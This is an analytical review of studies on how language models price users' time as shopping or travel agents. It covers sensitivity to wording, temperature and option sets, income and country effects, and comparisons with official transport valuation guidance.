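While debugging their code, the researchers found an offer that Gemini accepted or refused depending on a single blank space in the prompt. This happened even at temperature 0, with no deliberate randomness. They discovered the case by accident, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

The way models choose words makes the reversal less mysterious. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the usual procedure is mathematically the same as the logit model economists use. A language model gives a score u to each possible next word or piece of a word. If only "Yes" and "No" are possible, then at temperature τ:

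P(Yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_Yes − u_No)/τ))

Suppose "Yes" scores 0.1 higher than "No", and an extra space in the prompt makes it score 0.1 lower. At temperature 1, the probability of accepting drops only from about 52 to 48 percent. As the temperature approaches 0, the same change takes the probability from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero. A low temperature makes answers repeatable, but it can let a trivial change in the scores reverse the decision.

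Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments by answering with a single word or letter, without written reasoning. The models ranked the investments fairly consistently, but the strength of their preferences shifted when an option moved to a different place in the list or when the researchers added a third option that was plainly worse. These shifts changed a model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. An irrelevant detail may therefore decide the answer when a refund is near the model's indifference point, but should matter less when the offer is very good or very poor. The effects of translation are too large to explain this way, because translation moved the indifference point itself by many euros.

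### What chain of thought repaired

Chain of thought corrected some of the models' strangest answers. The models refused free money less often, and DeepSeek and Mixtral largely stopped rejecting round sums such as €10 and €100. A few sentences of reasoning may be enough to establish that waiting zero minutes is no inconvenience.

With written reasoning, the price of an hour fell in all six models rather than becoming more sensible, though for Llama and Claude the change is within the margin of error. Mixtral's price fell from €7.95 to €0.55, and Gemini's fell from 20 cents to below 10 cents, the lowest offer in the experiment. In their reasoning, the models may have focused on the user's free day and the snacks in the waiting room, both of which favour accepting, but the preprint does not test this.

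The boundary between refusing and accepting also became noisier in every model. This would make sense if the answer depends on the reasoning before it. A model that reasons first samples a whole paragraph at random instead of one word, and a different paragraph can lead to a different decision. The same agent might then refuse €3 once and accept it the next time, giving equally plausible reasons.

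Chain of thought can reveal a contradiction in an answer, but it cannot supply facts missing from the prompt, such as how much the user values an hour.

### Models trained to reason

Asking a 2024 model to write out its reasoning is different from training a model to reason. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared models trained to reason with models that were not, using choices between gambles given to 20 models and 360 people. One question offered an 80 percent chance of 5,000 or a certain 3,500, and another presented both sums as losses. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and varied whether they asked for an explanation.

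The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly reacted to the order of the options or to the switch from gains to losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted strongly to both, and were more sensitive to the switch than the human participants. Comparisons between the ordinary and reasoning versions of open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of this difference.

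Asking the models for an explanation was a poor substitute for that training. A one-sentence explanation brought most of the conversational models closer to the choice with the highest expected payoff, but a longer mathematical one often undid some of the improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved further from that choice with either kind of explanation.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested newer models on more rewordings. Each model chose between a 50 percent chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed 5 to 15 tokens, and the researchers estimated the guaranteed amount it treated as equal to the gamble. They used 37 rewordings that kept the information the same and 31 versions with an added sentence that should not matter, such as a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer. When they left out the most deviant fifth of the versions, these changes moved the amount by less than a hundredth of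 a token in GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Claude Opus 5 moved by about 0.9 tokens on both sets, and by nearly 1.5 depending on whether it saw the offers together or separately. The preprint describes it as the most stable of the four, but the reported numbers measure variation, so Opus 5 is actually the least stable. Still, a 0.9-token shift on a gamble worth 10 tokens on average is modest compared with the halving of GPT-4o's price in the first person.

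Mikaelson and colleagues also tested 15 OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with their built-in reasoning switched off. The later models were still generally steadier, so the improvement does not come only from reasoning at the moment of choice. They attribute it to newer models more often calculating the expected value of each option and taking the higher one.

That explanation may not apply to waiting rooms. Every version of the gamble has the same expected value, so a model that does the arithmetic will reach the same answer however the question is worded. But there is no formula for the value of an hour in a waiting room, so a reasoning model has to assume one, and the wording may influence what it assumes.

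Results outside simple gambles are also less reassuring. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) put 14 ethical dilemmas to 23 models in four wordings, including "should" and "should not". They measured the largest difference between wordings in how often a model endorsed the action, where 0 means no difference and 1 means a complete reversal. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 averaged 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary version. Other model families improved less, and in some dilemmas reasoning made the model more sensitive to wording. Differences remained even with the temperature set to 0.

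*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that all seven models gave different advice depending on whether the same odds appeared as possible gains or possible losses. With conversational prompts, repeated answers to the same version disagreed about 7 percent of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed about 34 percent. The average effect was the same with conversational paraphrases as with fixed templates. A model can therefore answer consistently when a question is paraphrased and still treat a refund for waiting differently from a surcharge for not waiting.

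An agent's answers can also be steady because it ignores context. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and several other recent models treated many decisions as purely numerical and gave surprisingly little weight to the stakes or to legal and moral constraints. Opus 5 gave such details more weight. An agent that ignores context might answer consistently however the question is worded and still put the same price on a delayed doctor's appointment and a delayed haircut, as Llama did.

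One remedy may be to state which facts count. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), emotional stories did not shift models' decisions in institutional tasks whose rules stated what the model could consider. Everyday purchases rarely come with such rules, but a user could tell her agent that it can reschedule haircuts but never medical appointments.

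## What an hour is worth in 193 countries

An assistant that is given its user's country doesn't have to infer it from her language. He et al. tested how models use this information by keeping the prompt in English and changing only the user's country. They reused Cedro et al.'s scenario, a partial refund for an hour in the waiting room, and their method of finding a model's indifference point.

For each of the 193 member states of the United Nations, the researchers made 49 offers, from $1 to $25 in steps of 50 cents, and repeated every offer five times at temperature 0. That comes to 47,285 answers per model for one wording of the prompt, and they used three wordings. Running the first wording on all five models cost about $70.

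The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, the French Mistral Large 3, and the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The experiments began in May 2026, so these prices are far more recent than those from the 2024 models, although Haiku and Mini are their developers' smaller, cheaper models. The researchers tried Gemini 3.5 in a pilot but dropped it because its long written reasoning made it too expensive. With the same 49 offers, Gemini's price for an hour was under $1 for a user in Afghanistan and $24.20 for one in Switzerland, the widest gap of any model in the pilot.

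### Prices by continent

The table gives each model's average price for the hour across the three wordings.

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.1 | $2.7 | $6.3 | $3.2 | $2.6 | $1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.3 | $3.7 | $6.6 | $3.8 | $4.3 | $3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.6 | $5.5 | $8.8 | $6.5 | $5.6 | $6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.1 | $16.1 | $20.7 | $15.3 | $15.1 | $16.8 |
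| Mistral Large 3 | $16.5 | $16.2 | $18.5 | $17.5 | $18.2 | $15.4 |

All five models put the highest average price on an hour in Europe. Four put the lowest on an hour in Africa, and Mistral puts the lowest on an hour in South America. These averages weight every country equally, so Malta counts as much as Germany. North America covers 23 countries, including those of Central America and the Caribbean, so its averages are a poor guide to how the models value an hour for a typical user in the United States.

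The value of an hour depends more on the model than on the continent. Claude's average price for an hour in Africa is about twice GLM's for an hour in Europe.

Suppose a clinic offers two GLM users, one in Africa and one in Europe, $4 to wait an hour, and the model values their time at its averages for those continents, $1.10 and $6.30 an hour. It would typically accept for the African user and refuse for the European. If both users would wait for $3, the European misses a $1 gain. If both would want $8, the African user gives up an hour for half of what it is worth to her. Both decisions are right only if the African user values the hour at less than $4 and the European values it at more. The same split would occur at any offer between $1.10 and $6.30, a range that includes ten of the 49 offers in the experiment.

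The models decide whether to accept the compensation a business offers. They don't set the amount, so a model that puts a higher price on an hour turns down more refunds. For example, a model that prices an hour at $13 will usually refuse $10 for an hour's wait, even on behalf of someone who earns $1 an hour and would have to work ten hours for the same money. He and colleagues' description of Claude and Mistral as relatively generous is therefore misleading.

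### How much a country's income explains

To find out what the prices depended on, the researchers compared them with three measures for each country: GDP per person adjusted for local price levels, the World Bank's figure for mean daily income or consumption, and a patience score based on research on people.

For each model and each indicator, they fitted a straight line that predicts the price of an hour from the indicator. They calculated R², the share of the variation in prices between countries that the line accounts for. R² is 1 if every price falls exactly on the line, and 0 if the line predicts no better than guessing the average price for every country.

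| Model | GDP per person (179 countries) | Mean income (113 countries) | Patience score (111 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

GLM's and DeepSeek's prices follow mean income closely. He and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned from their training texts to connect the value of time with earnings. But R² measures only how well price differences between countries match differences in income. It would be the same if all of GLM's prices were ten times higher, so we can't use it to judge whether $1.10 is a sensible price for an hour in Africa.

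It is less clear that income is a better guide to the models' prices than GDP. GDP includes government consumption and investment, which, as He and colleagues point out, do not directly measure what individuals earn. However, the two comparisons cover different sets of countries. Across the 83 countries with data on all three indicators, mean income did better than GDP for GLM and DeepSeek but not for the other three models.

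The form of the regressions may also matter. The researchers used the logarithm of GDP but mention no logarithm for income. With the logarithm, the predicted price rises by the same number of dollars each time GDP doubles, whereas with income itself it rises by the same amount for each extra dollar of income. If a model prices an hour in proportion to earnings, the income regression will fit better for that reason alone.

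The patience score explains little of the variation in the models' prices, which is unsurprising given what it measures. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2021), in *Universal time preference*, combined ten measures from six international studies. Some came from choices between sooner and later payments, others from survey questions about thrift and tradition, and one from walking speeds, clock accuracy and postal speed. The combined score also predicts countries' credit ratings and average years of schooling, so even its weak relation to the models' prices may partly reflect prosperity.

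### What "overvalued" means

He and colleagues call a country overvalued relative to GDP if a model's price for it is above the line that predicts prices from GDP, and undervalued if the price is below that line. On average, the five models overvalued 65 percent of countries in Oceania, 53 percent in Africa, 52 percent in Europe, 41 percent in North America, 28 percent in Asia and 24 percent in South America. GLM and DeepSeek undervalued every South American country under all three wordings.

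These terms only describe how a model treats one country compared with others, because each line comes from the model's own prices. They do not compare the price with what an hour is really worth to anyone. Some countries will lie above the line however low the prices are. GLM's average price for Africa is barely above the lowest the experiment could record, yet 53 percent of African countries count as overvalued. As He and colleagues acknowledge, the percentages also don't reflect how far a country is from the line, so a country one cent above it counts the same as one $10 above it.

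Using the logarithm of GDP creates a further problem. A model might price an hour at $1, $4 and $16 in three countries with a GDP per person of $5,000, $20,000 and $80,000, which is the same fraction of GDP per person in each. But the best straight line through these prices, plotted against the logarithm of GDP per person, predicts −$0.50, $7 and $14.50. An hour therefore appears undervalued by $3 in the middle country and overvalued by $1.50 in each of the other two.

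Most South American countries have middle incomes, so the shape of the line may account for much of their apparent undervaluation, particularly in GLM and DeepSeek, whose prices follow income most closely. Taking the logarithm of the prices as well would help test this, because the prices of a model that valued time in proportion to GDP would then fall on a straight line. Until then, the finding that models undervalue time in South America and Asia is weaker than it looks.

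### Three wordings of the same offer

The three wordings contain the same facts but phrase them differently. For example, the user is "located in" a country in one and lives there in another. GLM and DeepSeek gave similar prices for all three, with standard deviations between wordings of at most $1.20 on every continent.

The other models' prices varied much more with the wording. Under the first wording, GPT-5.4 Mini priced an hour almost identically around the world, apart from slightly higher prices in some European countries, such as $6 in France. Under the other two wordings, its prices differed clearly between continents. Its average for Europe was $8.80, with a standard deviation of $9. A developer who tried only the first wording could have concluded that the model values an hour about the same in every country.

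Mistral's continent averages ranged from about $9 to $18 under the first two wordings, but under the third its price was $25 for all 193 countries. Because the price did not vary, R² has no meaning, so the researchers left this wording out of Mistral's regressions. Claude's price under the third wording was also $25 for most countries. Nobody has tested which words caused the change.

Mistral's prices also depended on which offers the researchers made. In the pilot, its price for Afghanistan ranged from $12.30 to over $25 as they changed the number and spacing of the offers between $1 and $25. With the 49 evenly spaced offers they chose for the main experiment, its price was $20.80 for Afghanistan and $19 for Switzerland. Mistral's continental averages should therefore be given little weight.

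A model can be consistent without being fair. For example, GLM puts a very low price on an hour of African users' time, and this is one of the most repeatable results in the experiment.

### The floor and the ceiling

The researchers recorded any price below $1 as $1 and any price above $25 as $25. They chose the upper limit after a small test with ten countries, in which most of the models usually accepted $20. The limits kept the experiment cheap, but they hide some of the differences it was meant to measure.

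GLM's average of $1.10 for Africa means most of its prices there were at or very near the floor. The real prices could be 90 cents or 10 cents. GLM's average for Europe is nearly six times its average for Africa, but the true ratio could be much larger.

The ceiling can make a model appear to treat everyone equally. Mistral's $25 for every country means only that its price was at least $25 in each. It might have accepted $26 in one country and $60 in another, or refused every sum.

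The ceiling narrows the gap between continents in Claude's averages. If Claude's price under the third wording was $25 in every African and European country, which is close to what He and colleagues report, its averages for the other two wordings would be about $7 in Africa and $18.50 in Europe. Including the third wording raises these to $13.10 and $20.70, so an hour in Europe seems to be worth about 1.6 times as much as an hour in Africa, instead of 2.6 times.

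Making the offers in US dollars also complicates the comparison, because the GDP figures are adjusted for local prices and the offers are not. If prices in one country are a third of those in another, a $4 refund buys as much there as $12 would in the more expensive country. A model that required the same purchasing power everywhere would therefore accept fewer dollars in poorer countries. He and colleagues suggest that future experiments use local currencies.

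### Equal prices or local ones

He and colleagues take no position on whether an agent should price an hour differently in different countries. They consider some variation reasonable because wages, living costs and the cost of a delay differ, but recognise that people could see it as unfair to value some people's time more than others'.

The case for local prices rests on opportunity cost, which is higher where people earn more. Studies that He and colleagues cite put the value of time at about a quarter of after-tax wages in some settings and half in low- and middle-income countries. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) applies a similar rule in a system that recommends trips to simulated travellers. It divides annual income by 2,080 working hours and halves the result, so an hour is worth $8.41 to someone on $35,000 a year and $30.05 to someone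 on $125,000. In Yan, Liu and Yin's *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025), however, GPT-4o's value of travel time responded less to income than human travellers' did.

Governments have faced the same choice when deciding which roads and railways to build. Suppose two bypasses would each save 1,000 hours a day, one in a town where people would pay £20 to save an hour and the other in a town where they would pay £5. If each hour is valued at what residents would pay, the first bypass has four times the benefit and would be the better investment even if it cost three times as much.

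Britain uses national average values for time outside work, instead of values based on income. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* (2025) warns that income-based values would concentrate investment in richer areas and give less weight to people on low incomes, who may already find it harder to get around. The value can still vary with the circumstances of a journey, and it doubles for time spent waiting for public transport. The department has since replaced this version, which dates from May 2025.

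The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) recommends a single value for travellers who could use similar kinds of transport, and tells analysts not to substitute local incomes. But it makes an exception for planes and high-speed trains, because their passengers typically have higher incomes. It valued an hour of personal travel between cities at $19.00 by car or conventional train and $36.10 by air, so the same person's time was worth nearly twice as much when she flew.

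Britain uses British averages and the United States uses American incomes, so neither government applies equal values beyond its own borders. National values can also differ for reasons other than income. The American guidance lists recommended values for commuters in seven European countries, converted into 2008 dollars. They range from $6.77 an hour in Sweden to $18.52 in Spain, although Sweden is the richer country.

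The argument for equal values in public spending does not transfer easily to an agent that acts for one person. The money value of an hour depends on two things:

value of time = utility of an hour / utility of a dollar

Someone may therefore put a high price on her time because an hour matters a great deal to her, or because a dollar matters little. Börjesson and Eliasson (2017), in *Should values of time be differentiated?*, argue that appraisals of taxpayer-funded projects should account for differences in how much an hour matters to people, but not for differences in how much a dollar matters. They add that who pays and who benefits in the long run is crucial, and that this favours using travellers' actual values.

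With a refund, the person who waits also gets the money. Suppose an hour's wait lowers each of two users' utility by 10 units, while a dollar is worth 5 units to the poorer user and 1 unit to the richer. The hour is then worth $2 to the poorer user and $10 to the richer. A $4 refund that requires an hour's wait would leave the poorer user 10 units better off and the richer user 6 units worse off, so an agent should accept it for the poorer user and refuse it for the richer. An agent that valued both users' time at $6 an hour for the sake of equality would refuse for both, and the poorer user would lose a worthwhile refund without anyone else gaining.

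Income matters less within some countries than this example suggests. In the 2019 version of their study, Börjesson and Eliasson found that controlling for income changed Swedish values of time only slightly. Most of the variation between types of transport and journey came from differences in how much an hour mattered to travellers. That result may not apply across 193 countries, because incomes differ far more between them than within Sweden.

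The concern about fairness is more serious when a business can choose whom to delay. Suppose a clinic is running late and asks several users' agents for the smallest refund each would accept to wait. If the agents price time by income, the poorest user will usually be the one who waits. She may prefer the money each time, but the result is that poorer people regularly wait so that richer people do not have to. *Time-Equitable Dynamic Tolling Scheme For Single Bottlenecks* (2020) raises a similar objection to road tolls. It argues that policymakers should take a shortage of time as seriously as a shortage of money, and proposes charging groups of travellers different rates so that poorer travellers do not lose out on time.

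A low price can also weaken a user's bargaining position. If a business learns that agents will accept $1 for users in certain countries, it has little reason to offer those users $4, even if it would have paid that much. An agent can use the least a user would accept to decide whether to take a final offer, but when it can negotiate, it should usually ask for more.

Opportunity cost also gives only limited support to pricing time by country, because it depends on the individual's earnings. A well-paid engineer in Nairobi may earn more than a student in Geneva, but a model given only their locations will probably estimate that the student earns more.

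## Paying to save travel time

Every price so far has come from an offer to pay the user for putting up with something. Travellers more often have to decide whether to pay a toll or a higher fare to arrive sooner. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin had GPT-4o play a driver choosing between slow, cheap drives and fast, expensive ones. The original July 2025 version tested only GPT-4o, and a December 2025 revision covers three models.

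### Ranking thirteen drives

The prompt opens with a description of the traveller, such as a man in his twenties with a high-school education who earns $15 an hour. It then lists 13 ways of making the same drive, which differ in cost, travel time and whether there are trucks on the road. One is free and takes 40 minutes, and another costs $2 and takes 30, both with trucks. GPT-4o ranks all 13 and then explains its ranking. The prompt includes the instruction to "think step by step", but the explanation cannot have influenced the ranking because GPT-4o writes it afterwards.

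The original 13 options come from a 2001 study of American drivers by Calfee and colleagues, which also provided human values of travel time for comparison. Yan and colleagues added five sets of options in which saving time cost more. They gave all six sets to 128 imaginary travellers, one for each combination of four wages, four trip purposes (business, commuting, leisure and personal), two sexes, two ages and two levels of education. They collected 60 rankings per traveller for each set, or about 46,000 in total.

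The researchers assumed that the utility of each option depends on its three features and a random part:

U = β_cost × cost + β_time × time + β_truck × truck + ε

Here "truck" is 1 if there are trucks on the road and 0 otherwise. The three β's are weights, which should all be negative because drivers dislike costs, delays and trucks.

To estimate the weights, the researchers used a rank-ordered logit model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the driver picks the best of the 13 options, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on until only one is left. If V₍₁₎ is the systematic part of the utility of the top option, V₍₂₎ that of the next, and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is:

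P(ranking) = ∏ₕ₌₁¹² [ exp(V₍ₕ₎) / Σₘ₌ₕ¹³ exp(V₍ₘ₎) ]

Suppose there were only three options, with V equal to 0, −0.5 and −1. The driver would have a 51 percent chance of ranking the best option first and then a 62 percent chance of preferring the second to the third. The probability of that exact ranking is 0.51 × 0.62, or about 32 percent. The researchers looked for the weights that make GPT-4o's actual rankings most probable.

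As before, the value of time is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient:

value of time = β_time / β_cost

A ranking gives twelve choices from a single reply, far more information than a yes-or-no answer. But the formula assumes the same weights apply to the whole list. If a model compares the best few options carefully and then sorts the rest by price, the estimate will mix the two procedures.

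### How much the wage matters

With the original options, GPT-4o valued an hour at $7.92 on average. Ten minutes are worth $1.32 at that rate, so GPT-4o should usually rank a free 40-minute drive above a 30-minute drive that costs $2. Calfee and colleagues found that people valued an hour at $6.02 to $10.56, adjusted for inflation.

| Traveller's hourly wage | GPT-4o's value of an hour | Share of wage |
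|---|---|---|
| $15 | $6.74 | 45% |
| $25 | $7.80 | 31% |
| $35 | $8.38 | 24% |
| $50 | $8.77 | 18% |

The value of time rises only slightly with the wage. Its income elasticity is roughly the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent. Yan and colleagues estimated this elasticity by regressing the logarithm of the value of time on the logarithm of income, controlling for the traveller's other characteristics. For the original options, it was 0.22. A wage of $50 is 3.3 times a wage of $15, so this elasticity implies a value of time 3.3^0.22, or about 1.3, times as high, which matches the 30 percent rise from $6.74 to $8.77.

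An official rule that sets the value of time at a fixed share of the wage implies an elasticity of 1, so an hour would be worth 3.3 times as much to someone who earns 3.3 times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would be worth about 1.8 times as much. GPT-4o's elasticity stayed below 0.3 for every set of options and every trip purpose, and it hardly varied by purpose. Yan and colleagues report that human elasticities, which they take from a 2009 study by Shires and de Jong, are significantly higher and differ between business travel, commuting and other trips.

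The purpose of the trip also had a small effect. GPT-4o valued an hour of leisure travel 10 to 14 percent below an hour of business travel, depending on the options. One would expect business travel to be valued more, but the gap was larger in the older federal schedule for American transport projects, which valued business time at twice the rate of local personal travel. GPT-4o also valued a man's hour 3 to 7 percent above a woman's. Wages cannot justify this difference, because the comparison holds them constant.

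Yan and colleagues conclude that the average value GPT-4o places on an hour of travel time is highly similar to human values, but this depends on the benchmark. They acknowledge that their benchmark, from Calfee and colleagues, is lower than most, including the U.S. Department of Transportation's, possibly because of how that study was designed. Lyft's customers valued an hour at $19.38, more than twice GPT-4o's average.

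Which people's time GPT-4o misprices also depends on the benchmark. Calfee and colleagues found that an hour was worth 14 to 26 percent of hourly income. For someone who earns $15 an hour, that is $2.10 to $3.90, well below GPT-4o's $6.74. For someone who earns $50, it is $7 to $13, which includes GPT-4o's $8.77. Yan and colleagues therefore say that GPT-4o more closely resembles people with higher incomes. But the federal rule values time spent on local personal travel at half the wage, or $7.50 and $25 for these two earners. By that rule, GPT-4o would be nearly right for the lower earner and far too low for the higher one.

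On either benchmark, the value the model places on time differs too little between the two travellers. A plausible average is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent values each user's time well.

### How the other prices on offer change the value

The average price of saving an hour differs across the six sets of options. The regressions in *Valuing Time in Silicon* imply the following values for a woman in her twenties who has a bachelor's degree and is driving on business.

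| Average price of saving an hour | Value of her hour if she earns $15 | Value of her hour if she earns $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $6.60 | $7 | $9 |
| $9.70 | $10 | $12 |
| $19.40 | $18 | $23 |
| $29.10 | $24 | $33 |
| $38.80 | $30 | $40 |
| $48.50 | $38 | $51 |

The prices on offer affect GPT-4o's valuation of travel time far more than the traveller's wage does. With the most expensive options, GPT-4o values an hour at $38 for a woman who earns $15 an hour. That is about four times its value for a woman who earns $50 an hour and is offered the cheapest options. The $7.92 average therefore depends on the prices offered, and it matches the human range only for the options that Calfee and colleagues used.

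A driver who gave every minute and every dollar a fixed weight would behave differently. If she valued an hour at $8, she would pay for a faster drive only when it cost less than $8 per hour saved. If the options were more expensive, she would buy fewer fast drives. The estimate of her value of time might become less precise, but it should stay near $8.

GPT-4o's rankings are closer to those of a driver who judges each price against the others in the list. She considers the highest price expensive whether it is $5 or $35, and half that price moderate, so multiplying every price by seven doesn't change her ranking. Each dollar then counts a seventh as much, so β_cost falls to a seventh of its old value and β_time/β_cost rises sevenfold. In the experiment, the average price of saving an hour rose about 7.3-fold from the cheapest set to the most expensive, and GPT-4o's value of an hour rose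 more than fivefold.

*PriceBench* (2026), a test of agents that book hotels, uses the logarithm of the price in its utility function, so an extra $10 matters less for a $500 room than for a $100 one. The researchers therefore have to choose a reference price, $250 a night, to express a model's preferences in dollars.

A more charitable interpretation is that the toll gives the model useful information. A high toll can be a sign that the free road is badly congested, and a model with little information about a traveller might use the going rate to estimate what people in her position pay. Yan and colleagues cite research that found people's estimated values of time also rise with the prices in a survey, and they count the same effect in GPT-4o as evidence that it behaves like a person.

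That similarity is useful to a planner who wants to simulate drivers, but it is a weakness in an agent that buys things, because the seller decides which options to show. The woman who earns $15 an hour could save half an hour by paying $8 for a fast lane. When the other options are cheap, GPT-4o values that half-hour at about $3.60, so it would probably keep her on the slow road. When they are expensive, it values the half-hour at about $19, so it would probably buy the fast lane. If she would pay at most $10 an hour to save time, that purchase costs her at least $3 more than the time is worth to her. A seller could cause this by adding expensive options that it doesn't expect anyone to buy.

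Adding one more route may be enough to shift travellers towards a toll road. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) simulates ten identical travellers who choose between a free road that takes 45 minutes in light traffic and a toll road that takes 30. The toll is 30 Hong Kong dollars, and each traveller earns 25,000 a month. A second toll road was then added, which takes 37 minutes and costs 34 dollars. It costs more than the original toll road and is slower unless the original is congested, yet adding it moved travellers towards the original toll road. Marketers call an option with this effect a decoy. A standard logit model with fixed travel times would not predict this effect, because in that model a new option can only take travellers away from the existing ones.

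An agent could guard against both effects by setting a value for an hour of the user's time before it looks at the options, then calculating what each option costs per hour saved. The fast lane costs $16 per hour saved, regardless of what else is on the page.

### Driving, waiting and walking

GPT-4o valued an hour of driving at $7.92. By comparison, in the experiment by Cedro and colleagues, it required a payment of €5.32 (roughly $6 at mid-2025 exchange rates) to wait for an hour and €22.25 (roughly $26) to walk 5 km, which also takes about an hour.

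The difference between paying and being paid does not explain why GPT-4o's price for waiting is lower than its price for driving. In the Swedish research on travel choices, people's willingness to accept was 1.5 to 2 times their willingness to pay, which would turn $7.92 into $12 to $16. American guidance also values waiting and walking time at double the ordinary rate, which raises the range to about $24 to $32. GPT-4o's price for the walk falls within that range, but its price for the wait is about a quarter of the lower end. Part of the shortfall may be reasonable, since the wait is comfortable and a driver may have somewhere to be.

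The good fit for the walk is probably luck. The $7.92 comes from the cheapest of the six sets of options. If the calculation had started from the most expensive set, the prediction for the same walk would have been well over $100.

The two experiments also gave GPT-4o different roles. Yan and colleagues told it that it was the traveller, while Cedro and colleagues made it an assistant deciding for a user. A model that accurately imitates an impatient driver should overpay for a fast lane if such drivers do, but a good assistant should not. GPT-4o's price for waiting fell to €2.49 when the user asked for help in the first person, which is some evidence that the description of the role matters. But the model was still an adviser in that version, so the result does not show whether playing the user would raise or lower the price.

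Yan and colleagues also stated the traveller's wage, which Cedro and colleagues left out. This probably explains little of the difference, because raising the wage from $15 to $50 changed the value GPT-4o placed on time by only 30 percent.

The form of the question is a more plausible explanation. A yes-or-no question has the model accept or reject a single offer, so a general reluctance to take money from a business, or a habit of agreeing, directly shifts the price at which it accepts. When the model ranks several options, such a tendency affects them all alike and largely cancels out. However, a ranking presents all the prices together, so the model's response to each may depend on the prices near it.

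Research on gambles shows how much the form of a question can matter. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that four models tested on 28 pairs of gambles frequently chose the safer gamble with a modest prize but put a higher value on the riskier one with a large prize. Psychologists found the same inconsistency in people in the 1970s. The models' choices and valuations often disagreed even at their highest reasoning settings. Neither of the GPT-4o experiments asked the model to name a sum, so this reversal cannot explain the gap between their results, but it is a reason not to expect two methods to give the same price.

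The gap of about $2 between driving and waiting may need no special explanation, because changing the set of options or slightly changing the wording moves GPT-4o's price by more than that. The fourfold gap between waiting and walking is more informative. Cedro and colleagues used the same method for both, so the form of the question cannot explain it.

### Later studies of travel and parking

The December revision of *Valuing Time in Silicon* found that only some of the three models it tested had an average value of time similar to people's. All three responded to income, trip purpose and the prices on offer, but they differed in how strongly they responded to income and in the size, and sometimes the direction, of other effects. The revision therefore recommends rigorously checking a model's valuations before using it in place of human travellers.

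A newer approach is to ask a model directly what a traveller's hour is worth. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tried this to help agents that have not yet seen a user make any choices. They gave Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, a short profile of a Swiss traveller, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who earns 50,000 to 100,000 francs a year and commutes in second class. They asked how many francs the traveller would pay to save an hour. The model also estimated how much extra the traveller would pay to go by train or car instead of Swissmetro, a proposed magnetic railway, if time and cost were equal.

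The researchers turned these sums into the weights of a logit model to predict real respondents' choices in a survey. The model was right 62.5 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right about 35 percent of the time. A statistical model fitted to the answers of more than a thousand other travellers was right 70.3 percent of the time. On a score that penalises confident mistakes, Qwen's estimates did about as well as estimates from a survey of ten people.

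Qwen's predictions of travel choices are useful when no data exist, but they are only indirect evidence that it can estimate what an hour is worth. A prediction can be right because the model correctly inferred that someone prefers trains. In a test of the same method on real trips in London, adding personal details to the prompt raised accuracy from 46.8 to 61.9 percent. Those details included car ownership and a driving licence but not income, so much of the gain may have come from identifying who could drive.

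Asking Qwen for the statistical weights directly sometimes worked better than asking for an amount in francs. This method was 68.5 percent accurate on the Swiss data with the same profiles, but only 45.7 percent accurate on the London trips.

Qwen was also much too confident in its estimates. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range as well as a single sum, they had to widen the ranges by a factor of about 16 before an agent could learn from users' choices as quickly as it did with the researchers' own fixed allowance for error. A range of two francs on either side of the estimate would become 32 francs on either side. An agent that used the original ranges would need many contrary choices from a user before it revised its estimate of how much she values her time.

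The choice of model usually made little difference. On the Swiss data, six of the seven other models came within two percentage points of Qwen's accuracy. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, which produced implausibly large sums. The newer Gemma-4 did not have this problem.

Researchers have also used parking choices to study walking distance. The Heidelberg Institute for Geoinformation Technology (HeiGIT) had GPT-4o mini answer as drivers of different ages and incomes. According to HeiGIT's *New paper “Simulating Parking Choices Using Large Language Models”*, the model preferred spaces that were cheap, close and quick to find, and it paid more for convenience when the simulated driver had a higher income. HeiGIT's *New Paper “Utilizing large language models to simulate parking search”* reports that simulated drivers over 65 paid more for a shorter walk, and that GPT-4o mini gave more weight to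 reducing walking time than search time.

The effect of age seems sensible, and age is one of the facts missing from the Antwerp walking prompt. But the researchers say existing parking studies do not document the effect well, so it could reflect a stereotype of older people as easily as knowledge of them. A fit 70-year-old might pay for a closer space she does not want because her agent knows only her age.

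Descriptions of this kind don't always make a model choose as people do. *Toward LLM-Agent-Based Modeling of Transportation Systems* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a model given social and demographic details, and even a few example choices, did not choose between means of transport as people did. *Aligning LLM with human travel choices* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from previous work and instead uses travel data to learn which descriptions to give the model. None of these travel studies tests the leading models of 2026, so it remains open whether a list of prices still determines how much those models value an hour.

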